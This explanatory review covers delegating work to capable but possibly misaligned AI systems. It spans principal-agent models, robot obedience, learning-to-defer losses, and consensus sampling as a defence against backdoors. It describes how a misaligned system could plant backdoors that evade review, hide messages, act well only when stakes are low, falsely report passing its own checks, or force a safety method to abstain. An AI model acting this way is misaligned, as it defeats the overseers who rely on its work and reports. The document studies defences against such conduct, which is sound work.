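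In the paper's version, Alice also pays Bob a $50 fee, and the stated conclusion is that she should still delegate. Judged by average payoff, the fee reverses that conclusion. If she pays it every time, her average falls from 22.9 to −27.1, and even a perfectly aligned Bob would not be worth hiring. If she pays only when Bob opens the box, which is half the time, her average falls to −2.1. The conference version that Herrmann and colleagues published in 2026 keeps the original conclusion.

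### When better information makes things worse

A large enough improvement in an agent's knowledge can make up for its misalignment, but a smaller improvement may make the effects of that misalignment worse. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) studies yes-or-no decisions in which a principal knows how an agent's preferences differ from hers. Xu had in mind human officials who work with algorithms, but the argument doesn't depend on which party is human.

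Suppose the firm gains 1 from approving a safe code change, loses 9 from approving an unsafe one and gets nothing from rejecting a change. It should approve only changes that are more than 90% likely to be safe. The agent cares less about unsafe code and approves anything above 60%, so they disagree between 60% and 90%. Xu proves that delegating is strictly better for the firm exactly when the agent's evidence could lead to two probabilities, one below both cut-offs and one above both. These two probabilities must therefore be further apart than the cut-offs.

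The table shows what happens as the agent's evidence improves, assuming that the change is 50% likely to be safe before testing and that good and bad test results are equally likely.

| Evidence | Chance of safety after a bad result | After a good result | Agent approves after a good result? | Firm's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 45% | 55% | no | 0 |
| Moderate | 30% | 70% | yes | −1 |
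| Strong | 4% | 96% | yes | 0.3 |

Without the agent, the firm would reject the change and get 0. Weak evidence never changes the agent's decision, so delegating does no harm. With moderate evidence, the agent becomes confident enough to approve code that the firm would still reject. Delegation is worthwhile only when the evidence is strong. Xu shows that a better-informed agent can leave the principal worse off in this way, whereas a better-aligned one never does. Upgrading to a more capable model could therefore make delegation worse for the firm, even if the new model's aims were no worse than the old one's.

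In economic models of delegation, how much misalignment a principal should accept depends on what she doesn't know. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that she should delegate to a better-informed agent rather than ask it for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves her worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. Herrmann and colleagues object that classic models of this kind assume the principal knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI.

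### Reach

So far the principal and the agent have faced the same decisions. A more capable agent may also have options that the principal lacks, such as sophisticated manipulation, or get into situations that she never would, such as high-stakes automated negotiations (both examples are from Herrmann and colleagues).

In an example that isolates the effect of capability, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values. Alice can reach three boxes. One is worth 2 on average, one is worth 0, and the third loses money on average, so she leaves it shut. If she comes across one of the three at random, she averages 0.67. Bob can reach the same three and two more, worth 2.5 and 5, so he averages 1.9 when he comes across one at random. Alice should delegate to Bob, even if he takes a fee for himself, as long as it is below 1.23.

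Greater reach can also make an agent a worse choice. Suppose Bob can reach a sixth box that always lowers Alice's payoff by 10, and he opens it because he benefits. Her average payoff when Bob chooses falls to about −0.08, which is worse than what she gets alone. An aligned Bob would have left that box shut. Extra options are therefore much more dangerous when an agent is misaligned, and the more capable system is likely to have more of them.

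Herrmann and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which Alice should delegate to a Bob who is trying to hurt her, because his worst option is better for her than her own best one. A real example involving AI would be hard to find. The firm can partly control which options the capable agent has, though. It can let the agent write code without giving it the password to the live database, which removes some of the worst options and leaves most of the good ones.

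### When a robot should obey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) looks at the same trade-off from the agent's side. A human gives a robot an order, and the robot decides whether to follow it. The human knows what she wants but sometimes orders the wrong thing. The robot tries to help her get what she wants, but has to infer what that is from her orders. She is the weaker decision-maker but knows the goal better, so the robot hands over control when it obeys her.

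They define the autonomy advantage, Δ, as the extra reward the robot expects to earn for the human by making its own choice instead of following her order:

**Δ = E[reward from the robot's action − reward from the human's order]**

A robot's advantage is how much more it earns on average than it would by following every order, so a robot that earns 75 when obedience would earn 70 has an advantage of 5. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so a positive advantage requires some disobedience. Milli and colleagues prove that the optimal robot obeys blindly if and only if the human is rational, meaning she always orders the best action. If she makes mistakes, the robot can eventually earn more than it would by obeying her. More mistakes increase what it can eventually gain, but it also takes longer to learn what she wants.

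These results assume the robot's model of human preferences is correct. In the paper, preferences are weights on features of each action, and the robot's list of features may be incomplete. Suppose a coding robot knows only about speed and brevity and has three ways to write a program. One is worst on both features, one is in the middle on both, and one is best on both. The manager orders the middle one because it is the only version the auditors can read. No set of weights on speed and brevity makes the middle program the best of the three, so the robot concludes she made a mistake and overrides her.

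In simulations with ten real features, robots that were missing some of them obeyed too rarely. Their autonomy advantage could fall below zero, meaning the human would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. Robots with extra features obeyed more often than they would have with the correct ones, and still eventually reached the maximum advantage. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

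They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and works out which preferences would best explain each order on its own. If the robot's model is right, the ordered action should nearly always be the one it would have chosen under those preferences. If it often would have chosen differently, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. In simulations, robots with this test did better than those without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

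"Should Robots Be Obedient?" concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should lean towards obedience until their models of people are more reliable. This is hard to apply to a system with aims of its own, because the robot in the paper has none and can go wrong only by misjudging what the human wants. The robot also tests the reliability of its own model, and a misaligned system could falsely report that it had passed.

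### When nobody knows what the agent wants

Herrmann and colleagues assume that principal and agent are both Bayesian expected-utility maximisers. Each holds probabilities, updates them on evidence and picks the option it expects to be most valuable on average. They accept that this rarely holds in practice, especially for neural networks, whose preferences may be circular (A over B, B over C and C over A) or change with the context. They assume it anyway because it provides a benchmark for rational delegation, which people can adjust to their circumstances, and a lower bound on how difficult delegation is. If delegating everything takes near-perfect alignment even with a transparent and rational agent, an opaque one should only be harder to trust.

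The lower bound defends the negative result well, but it supports the claim that limited delegation can be worthwhile less well. That claim depends on calculations like Alice's, and she could not have calculated 22.9 if Bob's preferences changed with the wording of the question.

Alice also needed to know what those preferences were. Suppose she suspects that Bob may be hostile. A hostile Bob would open the second box unless he had seen the −400 elsewhere, and she would lose 41.7 on average. Before any fee, delegating is still worthwhile if she thinks the chance that he is hostile is below about 35%. A firm has no obvious way to tell whether the chance that its coding agent is hostile is 35% or 5%.

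One way to find out whether a system's capability outweighs its misalignment is to delegate to it repeatedly and watch the results. Herrmann and colleagues simulated this with a standard learning algorithm, which generally settled on the right choice when the payoffs did not vary too much. They add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. Rare harms are especially easy to miss. A system that causes serious harm once in 10,000 jobs, on average, has a 37% chance of completing its first 10,000 without causing any. A misaligned system might also behave well when the stakes are low and badly when they are high, in which case its record would be misleading however long it was.

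In *Robust Trust*, the economists Dworczak and Smolin (2026) assume less knowledge of the agent. A person knows only the probability that an adviser is aligned, and prepares for the worst if it isn't. When a question has two possible answers, the advice is useless if that probability is below one half. At exactly one half, a misaligned adviser that always gives the wrong answer can cancel out the aligned one. With more possible answers, the threshold can be as low as one divided by their number, because a misaligned adviser has to spread its lies over many wrong answers. These thresholds apply to advice, where the person still makes the decision.

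In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) let the AI decide and don't assume any probability of alignment. Instead, a designer chooses how much weight to give the worst case relative to the best. In one example, a treatment helps 4 in 9 patients and harms the rest, and the AI picks which 4 in 9 to treat. With unlimited information, an aligned AI would treat exactly the patients the treatment helps, for an average payoff of 4/9, while a misaligned one would treat only patients it harms, for −4/9. For a designer who puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case, the weighted average is −1/9, so the designer should treat nobody.

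The same designer can gain by giving the AI less information and letting it treat fewer patients. Suppose the AI's data cannot identify any group in which the treatment helps fewer than a third of patients, and the AI may treat only 1 in 6 patients. The best case is then 1/6 and the worst is −1/18, for a score of 1/36. When there are several groups of patients, a more cautious designer should stop relying on the AI first in the groups where the treatment nearly always helps or nearly always harms. The designer should rely on the AI longest in the group where the odds are closest to even, because the designer's own information is least useful there.

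## Learning when to defer, and what consistency proofs guarantee

A router has to learn from past cases how likely each system is to finish a job or do harm. For each case it needs the request, what both systems did, and a judgement of how good each result was. Most research on learning to defer deals with classification, where a model either picks a label from a list or defers to another decision-maker, called the "expert". For the firm, the model would be the capable system and the expert the trusted one.

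### The deferral loss

Mozannar and Sontag measure how well the pair works with the deferral loss:

**1[h(x) ≠ y] × 1[r(x) = 0] + 1[m ≠ y] × 1[r(x) = 1]**

Here x is the case, y is the right label, h(x) is the model's answer and m is the expert's. The rejector r(x) is 1 if the case goes to the expert and 0 if the model keeps it. Each 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The loss on a case is therefore 1 if the answer used is wrong and 0 if it is right. For the ten requests in the earlier table, two of which ended badly, the average loss is 0.2.

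Training usually changes a model's weights a little at a time, in whatever direction lowers the loss. That doesn't work here, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no decision and leaves the loss unchanged, and when a decision does flip, the loss jumps.

Searching for the best rule directly is also hard. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied the case where the classifier and the rejector each draw a straight boundary through the data. They prove that, even if some pair of boundaries makes no errors, no fast algorithm can always find a pair with an error rate even slightly below 50% unless NP = RP, which most complexity theorists think is false. Without the option to defer, a standard method quickly finds a perfect straight boundary whenever there is one. They also wrote an exact search program for the deferral problem, but it is practical only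 for moderately sized datasets.

Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the deferral loss. The difficulty is choosing one whose minimum gives the right decisions.

### Adding a "defer" class

Mozannar and Sontag treat deferring as one more label. The model gives a score to every ordinary label and to "defer", and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The model then takes the option with the largest share. If p_y is the share of the right label and p_defer is the share of deferring, the loss on a training case is:

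**−log p_y − 1[m = y] × log p_defer**

The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier, and it falls as the right label's share rises. The second term applies only when the expert was right, because deferring to a wrong expert gains nothing. It falls as the share given to deferring rises.

To see what this loss teaches, take a large group of cases that look the same to the model. Suppose the right label is A in 60% of them, B in 30% and C in 10%, and the expert is right in 70%. The average loss is then:

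**−0.6 log p_A − 0.3 log p_B − 0.1 log p_C − 0.7 log p_defer**

A sum like this is smallest when the shares are in proportion to the numbers in front of them. Those numbers add up to 1.7, so the best shares are about 35%, 18%, 6% and 41%. The model defers because deferring has the largest share. Dividing by 1.7 doesn't change the order, so the decision depends only on whether the expert's chance of being right, 0.7, is higher than the model's, 0.6. Deferring when the expert is more likely to be right is the best rule if every error counts the same.

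Minimizing this surrogate loss therefore also minimizes the deferral loss, a property called Bayes consistency. The surrogate was the first loss for learning to defer with this property. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) describes a second, by Verma and Nalisnick, which replaces the single set of shares with a separate yes-or-no question for each option.

### A consistent loss that still fails

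Bayes consistency assumes that training can produce any function. Real models can represent only some functions, and Mozannar and colleagues constructed a small example where this matters. The example has four groups of cases, and the expert is right in only one group.

| Group | Share of cases | Right label | Is the expert right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/8 | A | yes |
| 2 | 1/4 | B | no |
| 3 | 1/8 | A | no |
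| 4 | 1/4 | C | no |

The model has one score for each label and one for deferring. It can raise each score in only one group, and it has to raise them all by the same amount. Even with these limits, the pair makes no errors if the model raises "defer" in group 1, B in group 2, A in group 3 and C in group 4.

Suppose the model raises A in group 1 instead of group 3. Group 1 is still handled correctly, but in group 3 no score is higher than the others, so the model has to guess. Two in three of these guesses are wrong, which makes errors in about 8% of all cases. Yet the surrogate loss of this worse rule can fall to about 0.69, while that of the perfect rule never gets below about 1.22, so training would move away from the perfect rule.

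This happens because the first term of the loss penalises the model for giving the right label a small share, even when the model defers and its own answer doesn't matter. The perfect rule defers on every case in group 1, the largest group, so it incurs this penalty on all of them.

A surrogate loss is realizably consistent if minimising it leads to a rule with no errors whenever the model can represent one. Neither the 2020 loss nor Verma and Nalisnick's alternative has this property.

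### Repairing the loss

Mozannar and colleagues moved both shares inside one logarithm:

**−2 log(p_y + 1[m = y] × p_defer)**

When the expert is right, the new loss lets the model favour the correct label, deferring, or any mixture of the two without penalty. In the four-group case, the perfect rule's loss can get arbitrarily close to zero, while the worse rule's stays above about 0.35. The new loss is provably realizable-consistent for linear models and many neural networks.

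The new loss is no longer convex, so training can settle on a solution that isn't the best one. This did little harm in the experiments. On artificial data where a perfect linear pair existed, the new loss and the exact search program both came close to zero error, and every other method did much worse. The results were weaker when the researchers added noise and trained on 1,000 examples. The best possible error rate was then 7.5%, while the exact program reached 11.2%, the new loss 17.8% and the 2020 loss 21.4%.

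The 2023 paper left open whether the new loss was also Bayes-consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it was. They did so with a wider family of losses, in which c is the cost of deferring, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

**c × Ψ(p_y) + (1 − c) × Ψ(p_y + p_defer)**

If Ψ is the negative logarithm and c is 1 when the expert errs and 0 otherwise, this is the 2023 loss up to a constant factor. If Ψ(t) is 1 − t, the guarantees hold for any deferral penalty c, such as one that includes a fee. But the penalty for an error by the model itself is always exactly 1 in this family, so a firm could not use it to penalize a back door planted by the capable system a thousand times more than a bug.

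These losses also come with H-consistency bounds, where H means the set of functions the model can represent and has nothing to do with the harm cost. In its simplest form, such a bound states that:

**excess deferral loss ≤ Γ(excess surrogate loss)**

"Excess" means the amount above the best that any function in the set achieves, and Γ is a function that falls to zero as its input does. Bayes consistency applies only in the limit, whereas this inequality also applies to a model that has not reached the minimum in training. For the logarithmic loss, Γ(t) is √(2t), so the inequality guarantees an error rate within 1 percentage point of the best only if the surrogate loss is within 0.00005 of its own minimum.

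The full inequality adds a "minimizability gap" to each side, which is the difference between the loss of the best single function in the set and the loss we could reach by choosing the best function separately for each input. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, had already proved bounds of this type for a family that includes the 2020 loss. That loss still fails in cases like the four-group one, because the gap on the surrogate side may be above zero even when a perfect rule exists. In ordinary classification, the same kind of bound would have ruled out the failure.

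The stronger guarantees have made little difference on standard benchmarks. Mao, Mohri and Zhong compared six losses on three datasets. Accuracy ranged from 91.6% to 92.2% on offensive tweets, from 66.0% to 66.8% on predictions of reoffending, and from 96.3% to 96.8% on small photographs. Most of these differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

### Training both systems or only the router

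The methods described so far train the model and the rejector together, which researchers call one-stage or single-stage training. Two-stage training starts with systems that are already trained and trains only the router.

One-stage training, in which the classifier and the rejector learn together, lets the classifier specialise. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases and a classifier that can draw only a straight boundary. The expert is perfect on the larger group, whose classes no straight boundary can separate. A classifier trained on its own tries to fit both groups and may fit neither, but one trained with the rejector can leave the larger group to the expert and get the smaller one right. Joint training can also need less data. With 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five of ten classes, the jointly trained system reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with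 62.3% for a method that trained separate models of the label and the expert's reliability and then compared their confidence. Both methods are Bayes-consistent, so consistency does not explain the difference.

A firm with two existing AI systems is usually in the two-stage setting. It may have no access to the weights, and retraining a large model is expensive. There are also safety reasons not to retrain either system. Retraining the trusted system would mean repeating the tests that made people trust it. Mozannar and colleagues warn that a capable system trained jointly with a rejector may become bad at everything it hands over, which would matter when the trusted system was unavailable.

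For two finished systems, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) train a router on a loss that includes a cost for each:

**cC × log(1 + e^s) + cT × log(1 + e^(−s))**

Here s is the router's score in favour of the capable system, and cC and cT are the penalties for letting the capable and trusted systems act. The firm can set each penalty to 1 if the system fails to complete the task, plus H if its output does serious harm. A system's average penalty is then 1 − v + H × q, where v and q are its chances of completing the task and causing serious harm. Choosing the system with the lower average penalty is the same as following the harm rule. Unlike the one-stage family above, this loss can penalize a back door far more than a bug. Mao and colleagues prove that it is Bayes-consistent and realizable-consistent, and that it has H-consistency bounds.

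In the example with 10,000 requests and a harm cost of 1,000, the capable system's average cost is about 0.12 on ordinary requests and 1.7 on the 500 risky ones. The trusted system's average cost is 0.3 on both, and the two kinds of request are easy to tell apart. Minimizing this loss gives the capable system a share of cT / (cC + cT), where cC and cT are the average costs of the capable and trusted systems. That share is 71% for ordinary requests and 15% for risky ones.

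Another consistent loss would make the same job much harder. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard loss for a router over fixed experts, which weights each expert by the largest possible cost minus its actual cost. The largest cost here is 1,001, for a harmful output that also fails the task. The capable system's best share would then be 50.004% for ordinary requests and 49.965% for risky ones. With unlimited data and perfect training, the router would still choose correctly every time, but in practice a tiny error in either share would reverse the decision.

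The proofs need stronger assumptions when there are more than two systems. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, the two-stage results in Mao and colleagues assume that at most one expert is right on each case. Three AI systems that can all reformat a spreadsheet would violate this assumption. The paper's one-stage results for several experts don't need it, but they concern a model that is still in training.

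The experiments in the 2025 paper also show that systems with similar accuracy can defer at very different rates. On photographs of house numbers, two one-stage losses produced systems with accuracies of 96.1% and 95.8%, but the first model kept 27% of the cases and the second kept 79%. That difference would matter to a firm that pays for a capable system or worries about one.

### Newer losses for finished systems

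*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that lets a firm change its deferral rate without training a new router each time. The method gives each training case two weights, one for how well the already trained model handled it and one for how well the expert did. If errors are counted as 0 or 1, a typical setting gives a right answer a weight of 1 and a wrong one about 0.14. The router then learns to tell the two weighted versions of the data apart.

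Suppose the model is right on 60% of one type of case and the expert on 80%. The average weights are 0.65 for the model and 0.83 for the expert, a ratio of 0.79. If the threshold is 1, the router defers these cases because they are more typical of the expert's version of the data. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would leave them with the model.

Soen and colleagues prove exact consistency only when errors count as 0 or 1, and only for one deferral penalty and its matching threshold. For other losses, their bound has an extra term that is zero if the input determines the right answer. Moving the threshold is convenient, but the proof doesn't cover it. Moving it worked fairly well in tests with image classifiers trained on noisy or uneven data, where the method usually came first or second across a range of deferral rates. The method also usually beat an earlier two-stage loss. A simpler method,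 which predicts how much more often one system is right than the other, did better in two settings and failed badly in another.

Montreuil and colleagues let the router also choose what information the selected expert receives. For example, an older model might write a good password check if the router gave it the company's security guidelines. The best policy finds which information source, if any, gives each expert the lowest loss, and then compares the experts.

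One natural way to learn which expert and information source to choose is inconsistent. Suppose the first expert has a loss of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while the second has a loss of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without extra information. But if the training objective multiplies an exponential term for choosing the expert by another for choosing the source, it effectively compares 2√(0.10 × 0.90), or 0.60, with 2√(0.20 × 0.20), or 0.40. The router then picks the second expert, because the first expert's score includes the 0.90 loss from an option that nobody would use.

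Their replacement starts from one reference expert, whose errors are known for every training case. It estimates how often the reference errs, and how often each alternative errs when the reference is right and when it is wrong. If the reference fails 20% of the time, and an alternative fails in 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, the alternative's error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 20%. They bound the excess loss of the resulting decisions as follows:

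**excess decision loss ≤ B × √(max(N, 2/α) × excess surrogate loss)**

B is the largest possible task loss, N is the number of combinations of expert and source, and α is the weight that training gives to the reference expert. With two experts and one optional source, N is 4. If B is 1 and α is at least 0.5, the bound is twice the square root of the excess surrogate loss. On a fact-checking dataset, the method's average loss, including fees, was 0.576, compared with 0.584 for the usual approach, which treats every combination as a class.

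*Who Should Predict?* and its successors mostly examine whether a loss has the right minimum, while recent work focuses more on how easily training reaches it. Montreuil and colleagues note that losses with extra "defer" classes can fit the data poorly despite being consistent. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) estimates the probability of each label separately from each expert's chance of being right. It also proves a square-root bound on the excess deferral loss.

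### What the proofs leave out

All these results compare average losses on a single distribution of cases. If the firm's customers start making different requests, the router that was best for the old ones may perform poorly, and researchers have to test for that separately.

The proofs also assume that we can get the surrogate loss close to its minimum over the whole distribution, but we train on only a sample. Mozannar and Sontag give a separate bound for finite data, which applies to a rule that makes the fewest possible errors on the training set. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, one term of that bound alone is 2.7 percentage points. This is tolerable for ordinary errors, but it is about 270 times the firm's rate of serious harm, which is one in 10,000 requests.

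Another term in the bound depends on how often the expert errs. It is calculated as if the rejector had learned from only half as many examples as the expert got wrong. If the expert gets 1% of 10,000 cases wrong, that number is 50. So a very reliable expert can make the bound weaker, because there are few examples of when not to defer to it.

Missing labels are sometimes easy to work around. In one experiment, Mozannar and Sontag had simulated human answers for only 5,000 images, so they trained a model to predict the human's errors and used its predictions to label 50,000 more. The final system was 96.3% accurate, while a method that compares confidence was 95.1% accurate. This works when the labelled cases include enough errors to learn from.

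The consistency proofs take the costs as given. The 2023 analysis by Mao and colleagues requires only that costs stay within fixed limits, whatever their source. A consistent loss therefore leads to the best router for the recorded costs, even if those costs are wrong.

High penalties also weaken the guarantees. Montreuil and colleagues prove that, for the standard router loss, the excess deferral loss is at most 2√(C × u), where C is the largest possible penalty and u is the excess surrogate loss. Suppose the firm wants a guarantee that its router is within 0.01 completed tasks per request of the best one. If the worst outcome is an error with a penalty of 1 task, u can be as large as 0.000025. If the worst outcome is a harm with a penalty of 1,000 tasks, u has to be a thousand times smaller. A router might do much better than the bound, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

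### Learning from rare harms

To learn which requests are dangerous, a router needs examples of harm. If harm occurs once in 10,000 cases, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, so the firm would have to label about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one harm. Even then, the router could learn little from one example about which other requests are risky.

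The table gives the number of labelled cases needed for several related goals, all at 95% probability or confidence. It uses the 10,000-request example, where each of the 500 risky requests has a 1 in 625 chance of causing harm.

| Goal | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|
| See one harm anywhere | 30,000 |
| See one harm on a risky request, labelling requests at random | 37,000 |
| See one harm on a risky request, labelling only risky requests | 1,900 |
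| Measure the overall harm rate to within about 20% | 1,000,000 |
| See one harm anywhere if reviewers recognise 1 in 10 | 300,000 |

Labelling only risky requests takes by far the least work, but the firm has to know which requests are risky, which is what the router was supposed to learn. Guessing from the type of task can help. Requests involving passwords or payments are obvious candidates, though a misaligned system might do its damage on less obvious ones.

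It also takes a long time to show that a kind of request is safe. If harm is given a weight of 1,000, the capable system should keep a request when its excess risk is below 1 in 5,000. If the trusted system never causes harm, the firm needs about 15,000 labelled cases of that kind, all harmless, to be 95% confident that the risk is low enough. For 20 kinds of request, it would need 300,000 cases.

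*Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) offers a partial remedy, a cost-sensitive loss for imbalanced data with its own H-consistency bound. Such a loss can make better use of the rare examples a firm has, but it cannot give more weight to harms that are missing from the sample.

Unrecognised harms are worse than missing ones, because the data record them as successes. Suppose reviewers recognise only 1 in 10 of the harms on risky requests, so the recorded risk is 1 in 6,250 instead of 1 in 625. If one harm counts as much as 1,000 completed tasks, handing over a risky request appears to prevent harm worth 0.16 tasks but lose 0.2 completed tasks. The router therefore leaves all 500 risky requests with the capable system, and the firm's score falls from 8,700 to 8,000. More data of the same quality would only reinforce this decision. For the router to hand these requests over, reviewers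 would have to recognise more than 1 in 8 harms.

If misalignment is hidden, labellers could recognise none of the harms it causes. A back door designed to pass review looks like finished work, and a system waiting for a better opportunity may not have done anything wrong yet. No number of labelled cases would then be enough, so a guarantee against such harms has to rest on something else, such as what the firm knows about the trusted system.

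## Guarantees that rest on the trusted system

Some harms that reviewers miss may be impossible to recognise, even in principle. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) cites proofs that a model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking text or image so well that no inspection of the output will reveal it. Some flaws planted in code are just as hard to find. But if a firm has good reason to think that the trusted system rarely does harm, it can extend some of that assurance to a combination of the two systems without estimating how dangerous the capable one is.

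### Consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues argue that an output is more likely to be safe if several models would have produced it with similar probability. If only one model gives a brilliant answer, that model might be the malicious one. Their example is a random-number generator that the US standards agency NIST adopted because it looked like the best design available. It turned out to contain a back door planted by the National Security Agency.

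Their method, consensus sampling, takes k models, of which at least s should be safe. Nobody has to say which ones. Each round has four steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it produce an output.
2. Calculate how likely each of the k models was to produce exactly that output.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k.
4. Return the output with a probability equal to this ratio. Otherwise, start another round.

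The method abstains after R rounds without success. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, so step 2 is easy for anyone with access to those probabilities.

The guarantee is:

**risk of the combination ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models**

Risk here means the probability of producing a harmful output. The inequality holds for every set of outputs, so nobody has to specify which ones are harmful.

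The proof first bounds the risk in a single round. The chance of drawing a particular output is the average of all k probabilities, and the chance of then returning it is the ratio in step 3. Multiplying these cancels the average of all k and leaves the average of the s smallest. For any output, that is no more than the average over any s models, including the s safest. Summed over all harmful outputs, the chance of returning one in a single round is therefore at most the average risk of the s safest models. There are at most R rounds, so the overall chance of returning a harmful output is at most R times that average risk.

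### One capable model and one trusted model

A firm with one capable and one trusted model would set k to 2 and s to 1. The combination's risk is then at most R times the trusted model's, whatever the capable model does.

The chance of abstaining is (1 − Z)^R, where R is the number of rounds and Z is the overlap between the two models. The overlap is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the smaller of the two models' probabilities. With an overlap of 0.1 and 20 rounds, the method abstains about 12% of the time (0.9^20).

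Suppose that there are only four programs that either model might write when asked for a password check.

| Program | Capable model | Trusted model | Smaller of the two | Combination, R = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 9% | 30% | 9% | 79.1% |
| Plain, with a bug | 0.9% | 69.9% | 0.9% | 7.9% |
| Better design | 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Contains a back door | 5.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
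| No answer | 0% | 0% | | 12.2% |

The combination returns the back door about nine times as often as the trusted model would, but much less often than the capable model. The guaranteed limit is 20 × 0.1%, or 2%. The actual multiple cannot exceed 1 divided by the overlap, or 10 in this example. The combination also does far better work than the trusted model alone, because the capable model rarely writes the buggy program. In effect, the capable model helps choose among programs that the trusted model might have written.

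The combination never returns the better design, although the capable model would write it 85% of the time, because the trusted model would never write it and the ratio in step 3 is therefore zero. The inequality limits excellent outputs as well as harmful ones. If the trusted model would find a certain good solution once in 1,000 attempts, the combination can return it at most 2% of the time. Raising R loosens both limits, so the firm cannot get the capable model's best work without also allowing more risk.

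A hostile capable model could get the back door returned more often than the one in the table. If it put all its probability on the back door, the overlap would fall to 0.1%. The method would then abstain 98% of the time, and every program it returned the other 2% of the time would contain the back door. That 2% is almost exactly the limit.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that when s is 1, an adversary can force the method to abstain. Their guarantee against frequent abstention requires most of the models to be safe, which with two models means both. Setting s to 2 wouldn't help the firm, because the ratio in step 3 would always be 1 and the method would return the output of a randomly chosen model.

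The firm knows which model it trusts, an advantage the algorithm doesn't use. The firm could let that model answer whenever the method abstains. The risk would then be at most R + 1 times the trusted model's, or 21 times in this example, and the 12% abstention rate would become a deferral rate.

### Why long outputs rarely overlap

Two harmless models may have almost no overlap on long outputs, because small differences in style add up. In a synthetic test, Kalai and colleagues used two safe sources of 64 random bits. One produced 0s and 1s equally often, and the other produced 1s 52% of the time. The overlap between them is about 87%. At 6,400 bits it would be 11%, and at 64,000 bits it would be less than one in a million. Language models may not diverge this steadily, since a good model tends to continue in whatever style a text began. But Kalai and colleagues note that earlier experiments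 found little overlap even between models trained in the same way.

With an overlap of 0.1%, the method would need about 2,100 rounds to keep abstentions at 12%. The guaranteed upper limit on its risk would then be about 2,100 times the trusted model's risk, which is useful only if the trusted model's risk is extremely small.

Short, constrained answers are much easier. Suppose the capable model would approve a code change 90% of the time and the trusted model 60%. Their answer distributions overlap by 70%, so two rounds are enough to keep abstentions at 9%, with at most twice the trusted model's risk.

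For longer work, Kalai and colleagues suggest having a small model that is unlikely to insert hidden harms write the answer. Larger models could give it short hints or check its finished answers. For a theorem, the aim could be to sample only valid proofs from the small model's outputs. They present these ideas as directions for research and did not test them. A harmful hint could presumably still influence the small model, so the firm would have to limit what hints can contain.

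Kalai and colleagues expect consensus sampling to be more useful against back doors than against jailbreaks, at least with current models. A back door is a hidden trigger that someone has planted in the capable model, and the trusted model will probably not respond to it in the same way. But a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) can work on many models at once. If it makes the trusted model produce harmful output half the time, a limit of 20 times that rate is above 100% and gives no protection.

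They also prove that an adversary can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits per response, which is about 4.4 bits when R is 20. But leaks can add up across responses. A 20-digit card number takes 67 bits, so this limit would not rule out leaking one over 16 responses.

### Tests of consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues tested the method on images from Janus-Pro-7B, an open model. One of three sources hid a made-up 20-digit card number in every picture, and the other two were ordinary. A decoder recovered the full number from all 150 pictures that source made. Picking a source at random would have returned a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling, with s set to 2, returned none across 30 prompts.

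| Rounds | Abstentions observed | Abstentions the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 6% |

The predictions follow from the set-up, since both ordinary sources sampled from the same model and so overlapped completely. With only 30 prompts, the zero in the last row is probably partly luck, and the true rate of hidden numbers could be as high as 12%. The test was also easy, because the hostile source gave its own picture a probability of 1, which made it simple to spot. Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as a sanity check.

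A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), removes abstention. If no output is accepted after R rounds, the new method picks one of the rejected candidates, favouring those that came closest to acceptance. This adds a term to the limit on risk:

**risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models + (1 − Z)^R × ρ**

Here ρ is the chance that the forced choice is harmful. The paper treats the extra term as negligible for large R, but its size also depends on the overlap. At an overlap of 0.1 and 20 rounds, the term is 12% of ρ, and if a hostile model drives the overlap towards zero, it is nearly all of ρ.

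In the paper's main test, the new method reduced abstentions from 72% to zero and raised the "safe rate", the share of requests whose final response came from a safe model, from 20% to 83%. Each abstention lowers this rate. The share of requests answered by an unsafe model also rose, from about 8% to 17%. If an abstention counts as safe, as it does for Kalai and colleagues, the new method was about twice as risky per request. The unsafe models were simulated, and the test did not measure whether any response was harmful.

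### A backup that only has to prevent accidents

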